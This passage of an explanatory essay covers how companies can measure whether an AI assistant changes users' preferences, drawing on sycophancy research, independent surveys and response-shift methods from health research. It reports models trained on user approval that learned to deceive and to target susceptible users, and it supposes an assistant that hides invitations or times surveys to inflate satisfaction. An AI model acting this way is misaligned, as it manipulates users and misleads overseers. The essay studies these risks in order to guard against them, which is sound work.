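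A shorter period isn't a reliable remedy. Clickbait gains clicks immediately and loses trust later, so a system that optimizes only one step ahead will keep using it. Scoring by original tastes removes the advantage films have in the table, but it can also stop people from changing for the better. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on what a client wanted at the start. It might keep encouraging unhealthy ways of thinking that the client would otherwise have come to question.

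They compare RLHF for chatbots with the last row of the table, because raters judge a reply after they have read it. A reply can therefore get a better rating by flattering the reader or hiding a weakness, even within a single exchange. The comparison identifies behavior that training would reward, but experiments are needed to find out whether chatbots learn it.

### What experiments have found

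In 2024, Marcus Williams, Carroll and co-authors trained language models on approval from simulated users and found that the models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive them. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone else. An average rating would hardly reveal this, because the other 98% would have no reason to rate the models poorly. Because the users were simulated, the experiments show that training on approval can produce this behaviour, but not how often it does so with real users.

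Later work has mostly studied sycophancy. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that when raters reward affirmation, chatbots learn to confuse emotional support with agreement. It notes that OpenAI withdrew updates that had made its models too flattering.

The ratings favour agreement less than this argument suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to grade how far replies in three datasets agreed with the user. In the Anthropic comparisons that Wu used, raters preferred the reply that agreed more with the user in 35.5% of pairs and the one that agreed less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gaps in the other two datasets were 8.6 and 1.5 points. Agreement is also often appropriate, because users are often right.

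Cases in which the user is wrong are more revealing, and the datasets differ on them. When a user made an invalid moral claim, voters on Chatbot Arena, an open website for comparing AI models, still favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. In the Community Alignment dataset, raters from five countries favoured the less agreeable reply by 2.3 points. The two projects differed in their raters, their examples and what they asked people to judge, so a company could be wrong to treat either result as what people in general prefer.

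Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for the stage of training at which sycophancy appears. They ran three tests on three openly documented models after each stage. Before training on preferences, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. That training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. This is good evidence that ratings did not cause most of the sycophancy in these models. It is weaker evidence about a product that keeps learning from its own users, which is what Williams and his co-authors simulated.

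Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't remove the problem. Wu asked 15 AI models to pick the better of two replies, then calmly told them they had picked the other one. Nine almost always noticed the mistake. But when Wu told them that the other reply was much better and that they should reconsider, the typical model gave in 91% of the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than when the judges' instructions played those values down, though the researchers had looked for values likely to have this effect.

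Placing a profile of the user directly before the question had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by 7 points across 14 models. A company that tests its assistant on blank accounts may therefore underestimate how much the assistant flatters people who have used it for months.

### Keeping some measures away from the system

A company can protect itself by withholding at least one measure from training. Wu's undamaged reward model did this job in the experiment with 64 replies, by showing no gain while the damaged model's scores rose. But it was only another model trained on the same comparisons, and a company needs evidence from people. Suppose an outside firm surveys 1,000 users of each new version of the evening-planning assistant:

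| Version | Average score from the reward model | Users who say last week's evenings were well spent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 66% |
| 3 | 1.6 | 66% |
| 4 | 2.3 | 58% |

The reward model's scores rise steadily, but the survey shows no further gain after version 2 and a clear drop in version 4. The company should at least stop treating a higher reward score as an improvement.

Withholding a measure also means not using it to choose between versions. If the company surveys users of 20 equally good versions and releases the one with the best result, that result will be about three points too high by chance. Over many rounds, this selection can also favour versions that score well because of the survey's weaknesses, much as training on the survey would. The company can use one survey to choose a version and a new survey, with different people and preferably different questions,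 to judge that version.

Withheld questions work best when a system exploits the original questions. They help less when the system has changed what people want, so the survey should also include people who have never used the assistant. These measures cost money, and Kanwal and Tran suggest requirements should grow with a system's influence. A spam filter, for example, needs less scrutiny than an assistant that plans someone's free time for months.

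An outside firm has no reason to drop a question that might embarrass the company, and users may find it easier to criticise the assistant to someone who didn't build it. The firm should draw its own sample from everyone who ever started using the product, because a company-supplied list of active users would omit people who hated the assistant and stopped using it. The firm should also withhold individual answers from the company, which might otherwise add them to the training data.

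The system also must not choose when to ask. Suppose 60% of evenings go well, and that 80% of users say they are satisfied after a good evening and 30% after a bad one. Questions sent at random times will show 60% satisfaction. If the assistant learns to send 90% of its questions after good evenings, the figure rises to 75%, although nobody's evenings have improved. The outside firm can prevent this by choosing random times in advance and sending the questions itself. It should keep the schedule secret, or the assistant could learn to plan something special just before each survey. It should also report how many people didn't answer, because users who are unhappy with the assistant may be the most likely to ignore the survey.

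## Deciding whether preferences really changed

Even if an outside firm chooses the questions and the timing, people's answers can change because they come to understand a question differently. Suppose a volunteer rates from 0 to 100 how strongly she prefers an evening alone with a screen to an evening with friends. She says 50 before she gets the assistant and 65 eight weeks later. Before researchers conclude that her preference changed, they need to rule out this change in meaning, which is called response shift.

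### When a question comes to mean something new

The term "response shift" comes from a 1979 study in which the psychologist George Howard and his colleagues evaluated a course meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the course, although they said in interviews that it had helped them. Howard suspected that they had changed their idea of what counts as dogmatic.

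Most later work concerns patients who rate their own health or quality of life. Health researchers distinguish three forms of response shift:

- Recalibration is a change in a person's internal standard. A man rates his back pain at 5 out of 10, then suffers the much worse pain of a kidney stone, and afterwards rates the same back pain at 3.
- Reprioritization is a change in how much the parts of something matter to a person. After a car crash that leaves her disabled, a woman may judge her quality of life more by her relationships and less by what she can physically do.
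- Reconceptualization is a change in what a person thinks the thing includes. After a depression, someone may count exhaustion as part of mental health, having previously thought of it as physical.

Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, define response shift as an effect that occurs when change in the construct doesn't fully explain the observed change in scores. For the free-time study, their formal version would be:

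P(change in score | change in preference) ≠ P(change in score | change in preference, other variables)

Suppose the preferences of two groups of volunteers, one with the assistant and one without, both move by 10 points. If the question works the same way for everyone, the two groups' scores should also move by the same amount on average. If scores move by 15 points in the group with the assistant and by 10 in the other, something besides preference is affecting the scores.

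In *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods*, Sprangers, Sawatzky and colleagues (2023) add that an inequality counts as response shift only if the meaning of the person's judgement has changed. A volunteer who exaggerates to please the company also makes the two sides unequal, but this isn't response shift because she still understands the question the same way. Nobody can observe a change in preference directly, so every check for response shift needs an observable substitute for that change.

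### Whether a new order of priorities is an error

In 2010, the physician Peter Ubel and two co-authors proposed abandoning the term "response shift" because it covers both measurement errors and real changes. If a man rates his unchanged back pain differently after having a kidney stone, his new rating is misleading. But if a paralysed man comes to care more about his spiritual life and less about sport, and says his life is going better, he may be right. Defenders of the term reply that his scores from before and after still aren't comparable, because he is no longer rating the same mixture of things.

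Both sides have a point about quality of life, but Ubel's distinction matters more in a study of preferences. Suppose a volunteer judges evenings by how restful and how sociable they are. She gives the screen 8 out of 10 for rest and 2 for company, and gives friends 4 for rest and 9 for company. These opinions stay the same for eight weeks, but the weights she puts on rest and company change:

| Weight on rest and company | Screen | Friends |
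|---|---|---|
| 30% and 70% | 3.8 | 7.5 |
| 70% and 30% | 6.2 | 5.5 |

She now prefers the screen because her priorities have changed. A researcher who adjusted her score for reprioritization would remove the change the study was meant to detect.

By contrast, researchers should remove the effects of recalibration from the result. Reconceptualization needs more care. If a volunteer has started to count an online game with friends as an evening with friends, her answer may change even though she would still choose the same evenings. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by describing particular evenings instead of using broad labels.

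### Asking people to rate their past again

The most common check for recalibration is to have people rate both their current state and, again, their earlier state at the end of a study. If they use the same standard for both, the difference between the two ratings should be free of recalibration.

McPhail and Haines (2010), in *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change*, tried this with 101 older hospital patients, who stayed for a median of 38 days. They also asked the patients to recall their original answers:

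| What patients rated from 0 to 100 | Average |
|---|---|
| Their health on admission, rated at the time | 63.2 |
| Their health at discharge, rated at the time | 72.5 |
| Their health on admission, rated again at discharge | 45.7 |
| Their original answer, as they recalled it at discharge | 47.5 |

Patients' ratings at the time improved by 9.3 points, but when they looked back at discharge, they thought they had improved by 26.7 points. They also remembered their original rating as 15.7 points lower than it was. McPhail and Haines subtracted this error from 26.7, which left 11.0. Because this is close to 9.3, they attribute much of the disagreement to poor recall.

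The adjusted improvement equals the ordinary improvement plus the difference between the recalled answer and the new rating of the past. That difference was only 1.8 points, so the two results had to be close. Patients may have misremembered their answers, or they may have based both answers about the past on how ill they now believed they had been. Sprangers and colleagues similarly object that people with a new standard may be unable to recall an answer they gave under the old one.

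People also tend to infer what they used to be like from what they are like now and how much they think they have changed. A volunteer who assumes that eight weeks with an AI assistant must have made her less sociable may conclude that she used to be more sociable than she really was.

Interviews suggest that many people don't do what the check requires. For *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015) asked 24 cancer patients to think aloud as they answered questions before and after radiotherapy. Patients rating their past thought of the same period as they had the first time, and described it in a similar way, in only 60 of 162 cases. One 78-year-old man was supposed to think about the week before his first interview but thought about his life before the diagnosis.

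*Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a study of knee surgery, allowed for poor recall by counting only differences of at least 10 points out of 100. But the average recall error in the hospital study was 15.7 points, large enough to pass that threshold. The check is therefore better evidence of how people see their past than of what they used to prefer.

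### Rating the same fictional person twice

Researchers can avoid relying on memory by asking people to rate a person whose description stays the same. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) developed this method in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* to compare people who use the same scale differently. They quote the economist Amartya Sen's example of two Indian states: Kerala, where people live longer than elsewhere in India but report the most illness, and Bihar, where medical care is poor but people report the least.

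King and colleagues asked people how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. They then asked the same question about fictional people, such as Moses, who lacks clean water, can't vote and "suffers in silence". Moses has the same say no matter who rates him, so people who rate him differently are using the scale differently.

The free-time study could use a fictional woman called Dana, who gets two invitations a week, accepts one and turns down the other to watch a film alone. Suppose volunteers with the assistant give these average ratings of how strongly they and Dana prefer the screen:

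| | Start | After eight weeks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers themselves | 50 | 53 | +3 |
| Dana | 60 | 54 | −6 |

Dana hasn't changed, so the volunteers seem to be using the scale differently. After weeks of films, someone who goes out once a week may now seem quite sociable to them. By their original standard, their own preference rose by 9 points, and the ordinary comparison would have shown only a third of that rise.

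The correction works only if volunteers apply the same standard to Dana as to themselves and understand her description the same way both times. The assistant could change how users understand it. If it often tells them they need rest, they may start to think Dana turns down invitations because she is tired, not because she likes films. The company should check whether Dana's rating changed in the comparison group.

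Topp, Heesen and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, tested how stable such ratings are. They asked 93 people with psoriasis or multiple sclerosis to rate the health of 16 fictional patients, then asked them again three to six months later. Agreement between each person's two ratings was low, ranging from .11 to .55, but the average rating changed significantly for only three of the 16 patients. Topp and colleagues concluded that the method might not be suitable for detecting response shift in patients like these.

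Their results are less discouraging for large groups. The standard deviation of the changes was typically about 20 points on a 100-point scale, so we would learn almost nothing from one volunteer's new rating of Dana. With 500 volunteers, the average change would have a margin of error of less than 2 points. In early tests, people were less likely to apply their own standard to a fictional patient with problems they had never had, so Dana's life should be familiar to the volunteers.

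### Checking whether the questions still fit together

If a study measures a preference with several questions, researchers can check whether each question still relates to the preference in the same way. They fit a model in which each answer depends on a preference shared by all the questions:

Answer = *τ* + *λ* × preference + error

Here *τ* is the answer expected from someone whose preference is at zero on the model's scale, and *λ* is how much the answer rises when the preference rises by one unit. Suppose volunteers rate their agreement with four statements about evenings with a screen, and *λ* is 1 for each statement. After eight weeks, agreement has risen by 5 points for three of the statements and by 12 for "I feel rested afterwards". In the model, a stronger preference can account for 5 points of each rise, and a higher *τ* for "I feel rested afterwards" can account for its other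 7.

Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, describe how researchers usually interpret such changes:

| What changes in the model | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|
| *τ* | Recalibration |
| *λ* | Reprioritization |
| *λ* falls to zero or rises from zero | Reconceptualization |

*Detecting response shift in health-related quality of life measurement* gives an example from a four-week programme for people with high blood pressure. By the end, participants rated their social lives better than their worsening mental health would have predicted. The researchers interpret this as recalibration, perhaps because people had compared themselves with others. Their social lives might also have improved for reasons unrelated to mental health, and the model's results can't show which explanation is right.

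The method relies on some of the questions staying the same. If politeness raised agreement with all four statements by 5 points, the increase would appear in the model as a stronger preference. Sprangers and colleagues say that no existing quantitative method can show unequivocally that the meaning of people's judgements has changed. They recommend also interviewing some participants, for example by showing them their old and new answers and asking openly about any differences.

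Response shift seems to be common in health research but usually modest. Of the 150 studies that Sawatzky and colleagues reviewed, 130 found some, but the studies tested an average of 32 possible effects each. At the usual 5% threshold, a study that ran 32 independent tests would have an 81% chance of detecting at least one shift even if none had occurred. Overall, 16% of the tests detected response shift, about three times the rate expected by chance alone.

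The median size of recalibration was mostly between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations. In the free-time study, that would be 4 to 6 points on a rating with a standard deviation of 20, which could be as large as the assistant's effect. But a serious illness may change people's standards more than eight weeks of planned evenings would.

### When one value seems to fall because another rose

Researchers can also create an apparent change when they process the answers. In their experiment with an AI "thinking partner", Rahman and colleagues centred people's ratings of their values, which means that they subtracted each person's average rating from each of her scores. Centring makes sense because someone who rates everything at 5 and someone who rates everything at 3 have the same priorities. But it also means that a person's scores depend on one another:

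| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 3 | 5 |
| Pleasure | 4 | 4 |
| Tradition | 4 | 4 |
| Caring for others | 5 | 5 |
| Average | 4 | 4.5 |
| Caring for others, centred | +1 | +0.5 |

This invented person cares about others exactly as much as before, but her centred score has halved because she now cares more about success. Similarly, in the experiment, centred concern for others fell among people who talked to the AI, mainly because their average rating of all the values rose by 0.07 to 0.26 points. Their uncentred concern for others changed little. Centring doesn't affect the study's main result, which is the difference between two sets of values, because subtracting the same number from both leaves the difference unchanged.

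Questionnaires that ask people to divide a fixed number of points have the same weakness. If a volunteer splits 100 points equally among friends, family, rest and hobbies, then takes up running and gives it 20, she has to take those 20 points from the others. The new split still helps predict how she will spend her one free evening, but it doesn't show that she cares less about her friends. Researchers should also report the uncentred scores, so that readers can tell a drop in one preference from a rise in another.

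### Comparing two preferences measured in two ways

To check whether measures agree where they should, and only there, Campbell and Fiske proposed a table of correlations called a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

Suppose the company measures two preferences: for the screen over friends, and for planning evenings over deciding on the day. It measures each with a questionnaire and with real choices between vouchers. Volunteers choose between a film subscription and a meal with a friend, and between a booking for a fixed date and one they can use at any time. These are the invented correlations, with each measure's reliability in brackets:

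| | Screen, questionnaire | Planning, questionnaire | Screen, vouchers | Planning, vouchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen, questionnaire | (.80) | | | |
| Planning, questionnaire | .45 | (.78) | | |
| Screen, vouchers | .50 | .15 | (.70) | |
| Planning, vouchers | .12 | .48 | .20 | (.72) |

The two measures of screen preference correlate at .50, and the two measures of planning preference at .48. Both figures are well above the correlations between different preferences measured in different ways (.15 and .12), so the measures seem to capture something about each preference.

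The correlation between the two preferences is .45 when measured by questionnaire, but only .20 when measured with vouchers. Some volunteers may agree with most statements they read, whatever the subject, which could inflate the questionnaire correlation. The company therefore shouldn't treat a second questionnaire as strong confirmation of the first.

Researchers could make a similar matrix of changes between the start and the end, but changes are much noisier than single ratings. If a rating has a reliability of .75 at both times, with equally spread scores and unrelated errors, and the two sets of ratings correlate at .60, then:

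Reliability of the change = (.75 − .60) / (1 − .60) = .375

Two equally noisy measures of the same change would therefore correlate at only about .38. A researcher who finds a correlation of .30 may think the measures disagree, even though .30 is close to the highest correlation the noise allows.

### The results of the free-time study

After eight weeks, 52% of the volunteers with the assistant and 42% of the comparison group choose the screen. The company asks the question again ten minutes later, with other questions in between and the two options in the opposite order. The flip rate is 23% in both groups, so there is no sign that more careless answers in one group produced the gap.

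That same week, an outside firm surveys all the volunteers without mentioning the assistant. It asks whether they would rather spend an evening watching a film at home or at a restaurant with two friends. The company then switches off the assistant. Four weeks later, the firm offers everyone a real choice between a film with a takeaway and a meal with a friend who has already agreed to come, and pays for whichever they choose.

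Finally, the firm shows everyone who chose the film a record of their last twelve weeks, including any invitations the assistant hid, and asks whether they are content to prefer such evenings. In the comparison group, 80% of them are. The results for the assistant group could follow several patterns. The first two columns show how many percentage points more often this group chose the film than the comparison group did:

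| Outside survey | Real evening, a month later | Film-choosers who are content | What the pattern favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| +9 | +10 | 80% | A lasting change that people endorse |
| +9 | +10 | 65% | A lasting change that people reject |
| +9 | +1 | 80% | A change that faded, or that depended on circumstances |
| +1 | +1 | 80% | A change only in answers to the company |
| +1 | +10 | 80% | Undecided |

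A fall in contentment from 80% to 65% could mean that everyone whose choice the assistant changed rejected their new preference. Of the 260 people who had the assistant and chose the film, about 210 would probably have chosen it anyway, and 168 of those (80%) would be content. If the other 50 all rejected their new preference, only those 168 would be content, or 65% of the 260. If only half of the 50 rejected it, the figure would be 74%, which a study of this size couldn't reliably distinguish from 80%.

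If the gap disappears when the firm offers a real evening, volunteers may have lost their taste for films once the assistant was off. Or they may have chosen the screen at eight weeks only because their friends had stopped calling, an obstacle the offer removes because a friend has already agreed to come. To separate these explanations, the firm could have made the same offer to a random half of the volunteers before the company switched off the assistant.

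If only the company's question shows a gap, volunteers may have wanted to sound satisfied with the assistant. Response shift, where people come to understand a question differently, is also possible. If the assistant kept suggesting noisy parties, its users may have pictured a party when the company asked about "friends" and a quiet dinner when the firm described one. Interviews about what they pictured could help settle this. With 1,000 volunteers, the two results would have to differ by at least about 6 points to be distinguishable from chance.

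The last pattern is the hardest to interpret, because volunteers told the firm that they would rather see friends but chose the film when the offer was real. The assistant may have left them with a habit of staying in. They may prefer films but have found the firm's description of the restaurant unusually appealing. Or they may want to see their friends but feel embarrassed about having neglected them. Their answers to the company's question match their real choices, but politeness could have influenced those answers, so the match doesn't show which explanation is right. Averaging the three gaps doesn't help either, because the result, 7 points, fits none of the explanations.

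The firm could test for embarrassment by repeating the offer with someone the volunteers have only recently met. If the gap disappears, embarrassment becomes a more likely explanation, though some people may just enjoy meeting someone new. Until the firm has such evidence, it should publish all the results and say that it doesn't know whether its users' preferences changed.

### Rehearsing the study with simulated users

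A company might want to test its study on AI models playing volunteers before it pays real ones. The results could mislead the company, because a model may change more about a simulated person than the researchers intended. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), researchers described an imaginary user to AI models and asked what that user would choose. When they changed only the user's attitude to risk, the models often gave a different answer about which colour of phone case the user would pick.

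When Ren and colleagues told the models that the user preferred a particular colour, changing the main trait shifted an unrelated choice by more than 15 percentage points in at most 3.6% of 477 test scenarios. When they said that the user had no preference, this happened in 38% to 76% of scenarios, depending on the model. They call this difference the neutrality gap. Models often reported correctly that the user had no preference, but the main trait still affected the choice.

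The problem also distorted estimates of the effect the researchers were trying to measure. In simulated investment decisions, risk-seeking users chose the riskier fund 95 percentage points more often than cautious users when its brochure was vividly coloured and the safer fund's was muted. When the researchers swapped the colours, the difference fell to 69.5 points, even though they had told the models that the users didn't care about colour. These figures are averages for five models, two of which showed little or no distortion.

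In a simulated rehearsal of the free-time study, a model might make users with an AI assistant choose films over friends just because it associates technology with staying at home. Telling the model that these users have no preference between the two might not prevent this. Ren and colleagues didn't compare the models with people, so their results don't show how wrong such a rehearsal would be. But the results are a good reason not to use one to predict the size of an effect or decide how many volunteers to recruit.

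The company can instead test its calculations by randomly generating answers for two groups with a known gap of ten points and a flip rate of 23%, then checking that its analysis recovers the gap. To find out whether people understand the questions, it should try them on a few dozen real volunteers.
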